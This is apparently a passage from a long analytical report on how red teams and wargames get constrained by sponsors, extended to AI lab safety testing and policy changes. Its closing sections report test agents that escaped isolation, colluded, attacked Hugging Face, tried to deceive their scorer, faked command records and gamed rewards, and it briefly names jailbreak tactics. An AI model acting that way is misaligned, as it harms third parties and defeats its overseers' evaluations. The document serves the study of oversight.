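The board thought a red team needs "top cover", support from someone senior enough to protect it when its findings are unwelcome. Without this, managers lower down can deny the team resources or leave its findings unread. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives similar duties to the sponsor, who sets the question, gives the team its authority and must be ready to act on what it finds.

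The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, a British unit of the Second World War, gamed submarine attacks on convoys. Its first games suggested, correctly, that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 wargaming handbook relates that Admiral Max Horton, who commanded the convoy escorts, took the unit's course himself, and his support made the course hard for a junior captain to dismiss.

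Having a senior umpire does not ensure that a game's warnings are heeded. In 1902–03, two Russian captains played out a war with Japan and warned in their report that a surprise attack, without a declaration of war, could destroy a fleet at anchor. Their umpire, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, seems to have paid no attention. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in this way in February 1904.

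A senior officer's protection of the opposing force also fails when that officer is responsible for the plan being tested. General Kernan promised Van Riper free play, but Kernan's own command had developed the concepts under test. The promise would have been more reliable if it had come from someone senior to Kernan who had no stake in those concepts.

### A separate reporting line

A red team that reports to the manager of the programme it criticises may be "captured", as the Defense Science Board put it, and start working out what the manager wants to hear. The board's best example of avoiding this was the navy's security programme for its ballistic-missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s. Its staff looked for ways the Soviet Union might find the submarines. They reported to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections.

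The programme was still running some 30 years later, an unusually long life for a red team. The Defense Science Board credited its principles, which included steady funding, able staff and access to details of the submarines as well as the reporting line, so the effect of the reporting line alone is impossible to determine. The navy also had another reason to keep the programme, because what it learned about finding American submarines could help it hunt Soviet ones.

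GAO's auditors heard similar reasoning 20 years later when they examined wargames that the Pentagon uses for analysis. *Defense Analysis* (2023) reports that officials at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory felt able to resist a sponsor's pressure because they were outside the sponsor's chain of command. Federally funded research centres, which are independent bodies that do long-term work for the government, can refuse a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. Officials thought other in-house teams were more likely to slant results to avoid embarrassing their bosses.

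Contractors have a different problem because they want to be hired again, as do the firms that AI companies pay to test their models. Officials at one combatant command told GAO they had begun to wonder whether an aerospace company was using a wargame it ran to suggest that the command should buy the company's systems.

This testimony about independence comes mostly from people describing their own organisations. GAO did not compare the results of games run inside and outside the sponsor's chain of command. The more independent providers also lack capacity. The Naval War College could meet only about 40 per cent of demand for its games, and eight of the 11 combatant commands said they lacked the resources for the wargaming they needed, so sponsors often turn to contractors.

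One such team, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, gives independent advice directly to Britain's defence secretary, according to the UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). This should stop officials in between from softening the advice, but the secretary can still ignore it.

The most influential American team may have been a commission that Congress, rather than the Pentagon, set up to study the threat from ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that the commission's 1998 report had more effect on the management of missile defence than any other outside challenge. The board's praise needs some discounting, because the commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was by 2003 the defence secretary the board advised. But a team that answers to Congress has a protection that no reporting line inside the Pentagon can provide.

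### Independent referees and a written record

An independent opposing force gains little if the sponsor controls the referee, as happened in the Midway game and at Millennium Challenge.

The British wargaming handbook only partly removes the danger. The UK Ministry of Defence wants adjudicators to intervene as lightly as possible, so that they do not become the "dominant player", and wants the reasons for each result to be open to scrutiny. But the game director represents the sponsor and guides the controller who makes routine rulings, so the handbook relies on the sponsor to stay open-minded. Fort Irwin has stronger safeguards because its observer-controllers work for the training centre and both sides can check them against the instrument records.

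The ministry's handbook lists the features of a good wargame, such as a free-thinking enemy and an element of chance, but accepts that designers may leave one out for a "good – and noted – reason". Designers should keep an audit trail of every decision and the reason for it. After the game, they should also record who suggested each change. These records are meant to stop people from relying on a result after the conditions that produced it have been forgotten.

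Records help protect the opposing force, but only if people can see them. According to the Defense Science Board, the organisers of Millennium Challenge were supposed to document when and why they constrained Red, but the public waited about ten years to read their final report.

GAO found that ordinary wargames often leave even fewer records. The Pentagon had created a central store of wargame reports in 2015, but most organisations did not have to contribute. Several officials responsible for wargames had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. Some results were never recorded, and others were not shared outside the organisation that produced them. The Marine Corps planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days.

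### Careers and the right to dissent

Red team members usually have to go back to their old jobs, so they may keep quiet even if no one threatens them. The Defense Science Board gives the example of an engineer asked to challenge a chief engineer for whom he has worked and will work again.

The board expected the sponsor to encourage people to disagree, and to badger them if necessary. It recommended no formal protection for their careers, but it suggested choosing members partly for their professional development and reported that many members considered the work the best training they had ever had. Officers have less to fear from serving on a red team if it helps them get promoted, but the board gave no figures on what happened to members afterwards.

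To limit the effect of rank in meetings, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests in its handbook that everyone should speak once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people last. This requires no extra resources and might have helped the Japanese officers who kept their doubts about Midway to themselves, though it would not have protected them after the meeting.

Choosing retired people does not guarantee resistance to the control group, even though they have no promotion to lose. Van Riper was retired and wrote a blunt report, but the colonel who took the control group's orders in his place was also retired.

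A right to file a formal dissent protects the objection as well as the person, because managers must deal with the document. Neither the Defense Science Board nor GAO recommended such a right, though the board came close when it proposed that a red team examining a whole organisation should gather opposing views and make sure they reach the top. The best evidence for the right is David Orrik's 1998 dissent, after which the nuclear regulator restored its mock attacks on power plants, though press coverage may also have mattered. Van Riper had no such procedure for his report, and the leaders who received it never replied.

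### Findings that somebody must answer

Even an independent, well-protected opposing team can be ignored. Beginning in the early 1990s, the American missile defence programme assigned groups of about six young officers and civilian engineers to defeat its systems. They had no secret information about the defences and used commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools. Over more than a dozen projects, they designed and often built countermeasures, some of which worked in flight tests. The Defense Science Board called these experiments successful but could not tell whether they had had much effect on the programme.

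The board concluded that a team has to balance independence with contact, because it is co-opted if it gets too close to the programme and becomes "another sideline critic" if it is too remote. It recommended a process in which leaders seriously consider the team's findings in time to act on them, but don't have to accept them.

The best evidence that follow-up helps comes from the cyber teams, because commands usually improved when assessors returned to check their repairs. Flaws in a war plan are harder to recheck than vulnerabilities in a network.

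The Pentagon has been slow to act on GAO's advice on wargaming, although it accepted all ten of the recommendations made in April 2023. GAO's online record lists three as carried out, all on standards for the education or qualifications of wargamers in the navy, air force and space force. The other seven are open, including the first, which was to assess the risks, such as bias, of using the Pentagon's various wargame providers. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no update on that assessment.

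Even if the Pentagon adopted every protection, it would be hard to show that its games had improved. In 2015 the Pentagon began a drive to revive wargaming, and about five years later a practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

### Permanent teams and the alternatives

A standing opposing force can become a specialist in beating visitors in one place with one set of tactics. It may also keep imitating an enemy that has changed, as a Soviet-style force at Fort Irwin would have done if the army had kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to form a new red team for each project, mixing experts with clever outsiders. The missile defence programme took this approach, using different young engineers for every project.

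New teams take time to assemble and have no reputation to protect them, and the people they criticise may resent them or question their expertise. The submarine programme avoided going stale by changing its subject, moving from Soviet detection methods to the assessment of intelligence findings and later to terrorism and security in port. A permanent team with changing members and problems probably combines the advantages of both, although nobody seems to have tested this.

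Britain has since moved away from separate teams. Its 2013 guide was built around independent red teams, but the 2021 handbook that replaced it is mainly about a "red team mindset", in which people apply quick critical techniques to their own work. The ministry's reasons are that formal teams are slow to set up and expensive for overstretched organisations. But this gives up most of the protections described above, since a planner who criticises his own plan has no separate reporting line and has an incentive to find it sound. The handbook acknowledges part of this problem, warning that arguing against one's own plan is difficult and that a token challenge can leave people more confident in a plan that nobody has properly tested.

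The Defense Science Board thought that an organisation's culture would matter more than rules or putting someone in charge, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams are often hostile to them. It is probably right about culture, but if a commander who welcomes criticism is replaced by one who doesn't, a reporting line or a duty to publish is more likely to survive than the culture.

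### The closure of the army's red-team school

The board also wanted military colleges to teach red teaming, and the US Army soon had a school for it, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The school trained officers to question assumptions and resist groupthink. The U.S. Army (2014) described the school's mandate as helping students to "escape the influence of Western military thought". It dated the school's founding to 2006, but Coffee or Die Magazine, a publication about military life, gives 2004.

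*New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009) reported that a 2008 Defense Science Board study had urged the Pentagon to use red teams at every level, from policy to operations. But in 2020 the army decided to close the school and spend its $2.5 million budget on other priorities.

Critics saw the decision as part of a shift towards high-technology war with Russia or China. Steven Bucci, a former special forces officer, told Coffee or Die Magazine that the decision was "shortsighted". Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the school's course for red team leaders, called it the gold standard for such training worldwide, though he was clearly attached to it. The army was closing other small units at about the same time, including its Asymmetric Warfare Group, so the closure need not have been a punishment for the school's criticism.

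The school had a small budget, but few people would miss it. It belonged to the army's training command, which could close it without taking an opposing force away from any unit. Fort Irwin costs much more, but brigades need somewhere to train before they deploy, so the army has a reason to keep the opposing force there however often it wins.

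## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In nearly every case from the Kaiser's manoeuvres to the cyber exercises, somebody who wanted Blue to do well had some control over the test. The exception is the British armoured raid of 1934, in which the director made things harder for the force on trial. The cases differ more in when the change came, whether anyone wrote it down, and how good the evidence is. They compare as follows, treating the restored fleet and the scripted campaign of Millennium Challenge as separate decisions:

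| Case | What changed | Who changed it | Stated reason | Recorded? | Later claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge: the fleet | Ruling cut Blue's losses to four minor ships | Control group, on Kernan's order | Troops were waiting for a live landing | Yes, in papers kept secret for years | Kernan confirmed within weeks that Blue had lost its fleet | Strong, though the number of ships is disputed |
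| Millennium Challenge: the campaign | Scripts for Red's air defences, a surrender and its general's death | Exercise director and control group | Blue had not "set conditions" for the landing | Yes, in messages and the final report | Officials called the concepts validated | Very strong: the command admitted it |
| Midway game, 1942 | Nine hits became three; a sunk carrier returned for the next operation | Ugaki, chief umpire and the planner's chief of staff | None survives | No surviving record | None known; the plan went ahead | Moderate: one book by two participants |
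| German manoeuvres before 1914 | The Kaiser's side always won | Umpires and staff | None known | Only in a private letter and the press | The Kaiser had won | Moderate: Moltke's letter and one press cable |
| British armoured raid, 1934 | Tight area and timetable; harsh rulings on air attack | Burnett-Stuart, the director | Infantry morale, according to Liddell Hart | Unclear | Older histories: the army took it as proof against independent armour | Strong that the raid failed, weak that anyone meant it to |
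| Y-12 test, 2003 | Two guards saw the attacks beforehand | Disputed | None established | Only after an inquiry | Four wins, which inspectors rejected | Strong |
| Power plant tests, 1991–2001 | Extra guards and barriers for the day | Plant owners | Notice was needed to arrange a second guard force | Often not | Plants had passed | Strong: federal auditors |
| Cyber exercises | Bans on disruptive attacks | Commands under test | Safety and training time | Yes, in yearly public reports | Varied; testers warned of false confidence | Strong on the limits, but no count of refusals |

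Midway and Millennium Challenge are the only cases in which someone cancelled losses that Red had already inflicted. A power plant that hired guards for the day, or a command that banned disruptive attacks, had no embarrassing loss to cancel. We can infer little about anyone's honesty from the quality of the records, because federal inspectors had a right to examine the nuclear and cyber tests, while nobody had that right at the Midway game aboard the *Yamato*.

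### Sponsors, bosses and senior players

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) attributes most harmful interference to three groups of senior people: the game director's superiors, the leaders of the player teams, and the sponsor. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, once watched a director's superior and the sponsor's representative change a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. The sponsor lost information he needed, and analysts could no longer connect what happened before the change with what happened after it. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a player team redesigned the game during play, which seriously damaged the results for its four-star sponsor.

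He names neither game, so outsiders can't check the stories. He also writes as a director about other people's meddling, whereas the director of Millennium Challenge gave many of the orders himself. But his point about players fits that exercise well. Van Riper's report, published by the National Security Archive, describes how Blue's public affairs officer barred two role-players from press conferences. They were playing journalists sympathetic to Red, and the officer considered one of them a "thorn in his side". A real spokesman could do the same, but Van Riper expected that a real ban would have angered the Arab world and perhaps stalled talks, while Blue faced no consequences in the game.

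Sponsors often arrive with an answer they want to promote. Downes-Martin borrows three conditions that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected individual experiments to be exactly reproducible.

Plenty of honest research meets all three conditions, so they justify extra care but not an accusation. Millennium Challenge met at least the first and third. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, Kernan says the command had a "high degree of confidence" in the potential of its concepts after 39 smaller experiments and other preparatory events. Nobody was going to assemble another 13,500 people to check the result. The Y-12 test was easier to check because the site had already simulated the same four attacks.

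### Schedules and expensive troops

Some of the limits on Red came from practical problems rather than pride. During Millennium Challenge, Red asked to have terrorists shoot down one of the civilian aircraft carrying Blue's forces. The control group refused because real operations had left the computer processing Blue's deployment short of memory, and the run could not be stopped or changed. On the first two days, the control group also kept Red from disguising the relationship between the rogue general and his government, because the officials who would have had to work out that relationship for Blue were busy with their real jobs. Van Riper thought this second restriction significantly damaged the test.

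Red's terrorists also carried out 13 successful attacks in the region. According to Van Riper, the control group mostly failed to adjudicate the harm terrorist attacks had done to Blue, so the attacks had no measurable effect. All of this could help Blue even if nobody was trying to protect its reputation.

NASA worked under similar pressure before it lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the first accident and worked on the official investigation of the second, compares the two in *System Effects*. Engineers had known for years before each accident about the fault that caused it. In Challenger's case, hot gas eroded the rubber seals, or O-rings, in the boosters, and in Columbia's, foam struck the shuttle during launch. NASA stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget did not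 allow a thorough study of ambiguous ones.

Exercise staff probably make the same distinction. They will halt play if a real aircraft is in danger, but they can always put off asking whether the results are still valid until the troops have gone home and it is too late to rerun the battle.

### Referees who depend on the tested side

NASA reviewed each launch in a formal, adversarial process open to all. The review did not stop flights with eroding seals or falling foam, because the reviewers got their information from the project engineers, who had already judged the faults acceptable. The agency's internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way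 an organisation's structure keeps overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything.

Ugaki's position was simpler, since he was both chief umpire and the right-hand man of the officer whose plan was being tested. The Y-12 case is closer to NASA's. NASA had shifted safety work to contractors to save money and lost some of its own ability to check that work. At Y-12 in 2012, federal officials lacked the expertise to check a written test for the guards, so inspectors sent it to the contractor, and the test reached the guards. The covering email did not specifically tell the recipient to keep the test secret, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*.

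NASA and Y-12 had both been warned. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre's safety staff remained under the centre's director and were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2004, the DOE Office of Inspector General recommended stronger barriers at Y-12 between the people who planned tests and the guards who took them.

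### Careers and sincere disbelief

The explanation that umpires were protecting their careers is plausible but hard to prove. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) applies it to the Midway wargame, saying the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they "did not want to offend their betters". But in Fuchida and Okumiya's book, Okumiya, as umpire, announced the hits and his superior, Ugaki, reduced them, so Okumiya was not deferential, at least until Ugaki spoke.

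Downes-Martin describes a subtler incentive for a weak game director to give in to bad advice. Officers change jobs every year or two, so the director is betting that the sponsor won't discover the damage before one of them moves on. Millennium Challenge doesn't fit this explanation well, because the complaints reached the press the day after it ended.

The officers who changed the rules may have been driven more by disbelief in the results than by ambition. Ugaki had reason to doubt that high-level bombers could hit moving ships, and the control group in 2002 apparently believed that Red would switch to mobile phones once Blue had bombed its other communications. Downes-Martin cites research suggesting that successful senior people overestimate their control of events, particularly when chance plays a large part. If so, the officers who can overrule a die roll are among the people most likely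 to think it is wrong.

Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" helps explain how one such ruling leads to others. It means that people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from their own standards as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA's engineers tried to solve the O-ring problem with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the agency came to see the remaining risk as acceptable. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, and they believed that following the rules had made the flights safe.

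The control group's decisions in 2002 followed a similar course. After the naval attack it restored ships, then twice rewrote the existing limits on night fighting, then told air defences to reveal themselves, and within two weeks it was writing the enemy general's death into the exercise. Each step had a practical reason and seemed less shocking after the one before. The comparison with NASA is limited because every safe landing gave the engineers some real evidence, even if they misread it. An umpire who overrules a defeat usually gets no evidence for or against the decision, since most plans are never used against the enemy they were written for.

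### What a win is worth after a reset

A small calculation shows how much information overturning a result destroys. Suppose that half of all plans are sound, and that in a fair game a sound plan wins 80 per cent of the time and a flawed one 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but any others in which sound plans win more often than flawed ones would show the same pattern.

If 500 sound plans and 500 flawed ones were tested in fair games, 400 of the sound plans and 150 of the flawed ones might win. The chance that a winning plan was sound would then be 400 out of 550, or about 73 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the games.

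Now suppose that directors overturn some of the losses and report them as wins, without regard to whether the plan is sound:

| Losses overturned | Sound plans reported as winning | Flawed plans reported as winning | Chance that a reported winner is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Half | 450 | 325 | 58% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Overturning half the losses removes about two thirds of the confidence a win should add. If directors overturn every loss, every plan wins and the commander learns nothing from a win. A commander who doesn't know about the practice is even worse off, because he will still have 73 per cent confidence in each plan that wins.

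Reporting the first result solves these problems. In the middle row, directors report 775 wins, of which 550 were real and 225 began as losses. If they identify which are which, the share of sound plans among the real winners returns to 73 per cent. Of the other 225 plans, 50 are sound, or 22 per cent. The directors can still restore every sunken ship and continue training, at no loss to the commander.

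The loss is the more informative result here, since it lowers confidence by 28 points while a win raises it by 23. It also identifies "how your systems are going to fail", whereas a win reveals one possible way to succeed, according to Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer quoted in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game*.

Replaying the game fairly does less harm than overturning the result, but hiding the first attempt still costs something. If every losing plan gets one fair replay and the report gives only the better result, a winner has a 65 per cent chance of being sound. A commander who knew that a particular plan had lost and then won would put it at 43 per cent. (This assumes that the luck in one game has no bearing on the next.)

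An umpire in Ugaki's position could defend overturning losses as flukes only if he were very good at telling sound plans from flawed ones. If he overturned every loss by a sound plan and no others, the chance that a winning plan was sound would be about 77 per cent, slightly higher than the 73 per cent in an untouched game. Even to keep it at 73 per cent, he must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a sound plan's loss as a flawed plan's, and an officer who could tell the plans apart that well would hardly need the game to judge them.

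### Whether resets are routine

Defenders of the organisers can argue that resets are routine and that these cases are famous only because somebody complained. When a reporter said in September 2002 that he had been told fleets get refloated in wargames, Kernan answered, "Sure." He had an interest in saying so, but the standard manuals also let directors do this.

Most of these resets may well be harmless, because the calculation above applies only when someone treats the win as evidence. Appleget, Kline and Burks divide wargames into educational, experiential and analytic ones, and only the analytic kind is meant to produce findings for a sponsor.

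Restrictions on the commanders also have a long history. In 1930 the Royal Air Force, then 12 years old, gave both opposing commanders complete freedom of action in its air exercises for the first time, according to *Some Lessons of the Air Exercises 1930*. Every earlier exercise had presumably restricted at least one commander, and hardly anyone remembers those exercises as scandals. Professionals have also discussed the faults of their games at length. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), which came out of talks between a research organisation and the Naval War College's gaming department, divides a wargame into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, to classify how games fail. That suggests failures were familiar, though many would have been honest mistakes.

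The first half of the defence is probably right, but the second half, that only complaints made these cases look bad, is less convincing because the Millennium Challenge command itself conceded that it had scripted the outcome. If directors routinely overturn losses in analytic games without recording them, the practice does more damage than a single notorious case would, since it lowers the value of every reported win.

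### What the famous cases cannot show

Each of these cases came to light through some kind of accident. Van Riper's complaints reached a newspaper. Okumiya and Fuchida wrote their book after Japan lost the war, for readers who wanted to know whom to blame. Moltke's widow published his letter to defend him. At Y-12, the guards won two attacks that the computer had predicted they would lose, so cheating in a test they were expected to win would probably have escaped notice.

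Eight cases found in this way can't show how common the practice is. They would imply about 16 rigged games if half of all rigged games led to a lasting public complaint, but about 8,000 if only one in a thousand did. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or how many games armed forces have played in total. The sample is also likely to overrepresent dramatic disputes, because officers who accepted the umpire's ruling without complaint left nothing for historians to find.

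Retelling makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because repeated accounts of the same two games add no new cases. Within two months of Millennium Challenge, the U.S. Naval Institute column had paired it with Midway, and later writers have kept the pairing. Cox, in his overview for the US Navy's history office, states the disputed Midway ruling as fact in a single parenthesis.

The best evidence of how often such cases occur comes from offices that reported every year, whether or not there was a scandal. In the 2014 fiscal year, Pentagon testers assessed nine exercises run by combatant commands and three run by the services. Their report, DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, warned that the limits organisers usually put on the attack teams could give the people being trained a "false sense of security". Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the same office's list of the most frequent gaps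 still included too little time on the network and unrealistic rules of engagement.

Limits on Red therefore seem to have been normal in this programme, and the auditors' figures on extra guards support a similar conclusion about American power plants before 2001. Both findings concern restrictions set before play began. No comparable figures exist for losses that a director overturned afterwards, so anyone who claims that most wargames are rigged, or that hardly any are, is guessing.

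## How AI labs test their models, and where the lab sets the terms

Like the power plants and the military commands, companies that build advanced AI can shape a test before it starts. They choose how to test a model, run most of the tests themselves and decide from the results whether to release it. In wargame terms, Blue is the model and its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

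Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the results of safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what its researchers work on next, according to its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built".

### Red teams, capability tests and outside evaluators

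A red team attacks a model to find requests that get past its safeguards. A tester might ask for help making a nerve agent and, when the model refuses, present the request as fiction, translate it or break it into harmless-looking parts. If one version works, the company can add a filter or train the model to refuse it. Companies also use other AI models to write such attacks, which lets them try thousands.

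A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do without safeguards, so testers often remove them first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for such tests, focuses on three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. In the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and work through a long task by itself) receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw. To prove that it broke in, the agent must retrieve hidden data called a flag.

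A general wants his plan to do well in a wargame, but a company that hopes to release a model may prefer a low score on a capability test, because a high score can oblige it to add safeguards. Careless testing can easily produce a low score. To find out what the model can do, testers have to give it suitable tools, enough time and repeated attempts.

Other tests examine how a model behaves. Anthropic sums up the question as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input might be a question about a drug dose, where a bad answer could hurt someone who meant no harm. For an agent, the input is often a long task with a warning or restriction somewhere in it.

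External evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, run their own tests. But they need the company's permission to use a model before its release, because the company owns it.

### What the company decides

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a cyberattack. It normally makes five decisions:

1. Which version to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and testing an early one saves time, but further training may make the released model more capable.
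2. How long the testers get.
3. What access they have. A tester who can only type questions learns less than one who can switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning.
4. What counts as a failure. The company sets the score at which it must add safeguards, and also chooses which dangers to test for.
5. What to publish. Companies usually describe the results in a "system card" that comes out with the model, and they choose how much detail it contains.

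A company can have good reasons for a restrictive choice at any of these points, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a recipe for a weapon out of a public document. But each choice can also make a model look safer than it is. The list of dangers is easy to overlook because leaving a danger off it means no test results will show that danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

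How much testing time matters depends on the kind of test. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, testers have a 39 per cent chance of seeing it in 500 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. Computers can make 3,000 short runs overnight, so a company that automates this work can finish sooner and still find more. Automation helps much less when a biologist has to work out whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory, or when an outside tester has to learn how to get the best results from an unfamiliar model.

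### Days of testing at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some now had less than a week with a new model, which one current tester called "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

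Four days later, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, which relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That is a legitimate way to save time. GPT-4 may also be an unfair comparison, because in 2023 OpenAI released major models less often and had less practice at testing them.

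OpenAI's shorter testing schedule was not a reset, because it did not cancel any result. Like the American nuclear regulator's cut from three mock attacks per plant to one, it gives testers fewer chances to find a weakness. Whether it was an ordinary revision depends on how much the quicker tests miss. OpenAI could show this by testing one model on both the short and long schedules and publishing both sets of results.

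### A clause about rivals

Under the same framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

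The reasoning is that withholding a capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere. This is often true, but a second unprotected model can still add to the danger, because it may be better or cheaper than the first. If every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements in turn. The third condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it is met.

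This is a mild rule change, because OpenAI announced it in advance and adopting the clause did not by itself relax any safeguard. The organisers of Millennium Challenge, by contrast, rewrote their night rules during play. The promise of public acknowledgement is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

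Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Level 3, or ASL-3, is meant to make a model harder to misuse and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, as the company's first model under this standard.

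Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to be able to stop an employee from stealing the weights if that employee already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor and described such employees as "sophisticated insiders". Critics answered that outsiders did not know how many employees had this access, and that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

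Defending against a trusted employee is much harder than defending against a stranger, so some limit was reasonable. Anthropic had also not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. Under the old wording, Anthropic might therefore still have been able to release the model, but not to say that it met ASL-3.

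The closest military or nuclear parallel is when the nuclear regulator removed certain weapons from the attack that power plants had to withstand. In both cases the organisation narrowed the threat before anyone judged the defence against it. Anthropic's timing looks bad, but the company did not hide the change. Its website lists the May version with a marked-up comparison with the old text, as it does for most later versions. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's security would have failed under the old rule.

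Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the May policy still did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had "ruled out" Opus 4 needing ASL-4 protections, which readers could not easily check without a full definition.

### The end of the promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".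 A board member wrote that the company preferred responding flexibly to binding itself in advance.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open. The policy (2026) does have sections on regular risk reports, redactions, and how outside reviewers are selected and what access they have. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any AI company were worthless.

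The February decision is the most serious rule change of the four episodes because it altered what happens after a bad result. A failed test could previously oblige the company to stop, but now the company decides what to do and explains its decision.

Anthropic argues, fairly, that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. But it could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. An ordinary revision would respond to something the company had learned about its tests or protections, not to what its rivals are doing.

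Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had done so by the end of the summer. But the company made that decision voluntarily and can decide differently next time.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AI companies have also published results that embarrassed them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour at its offices. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

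About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command, though the fakes were small experiments and easy to spot.

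OpenAI's own report was also unflattering. It found that training may have reinforced the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent, asked to recreate a program, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

OpenAI nevertheless set the terms of METR's work. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI examined the failure of its safeguards itself, with advice from outside firms including the security company CrowdStrike.

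The time limit was less rigid than some accounts suggest. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the permitted period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

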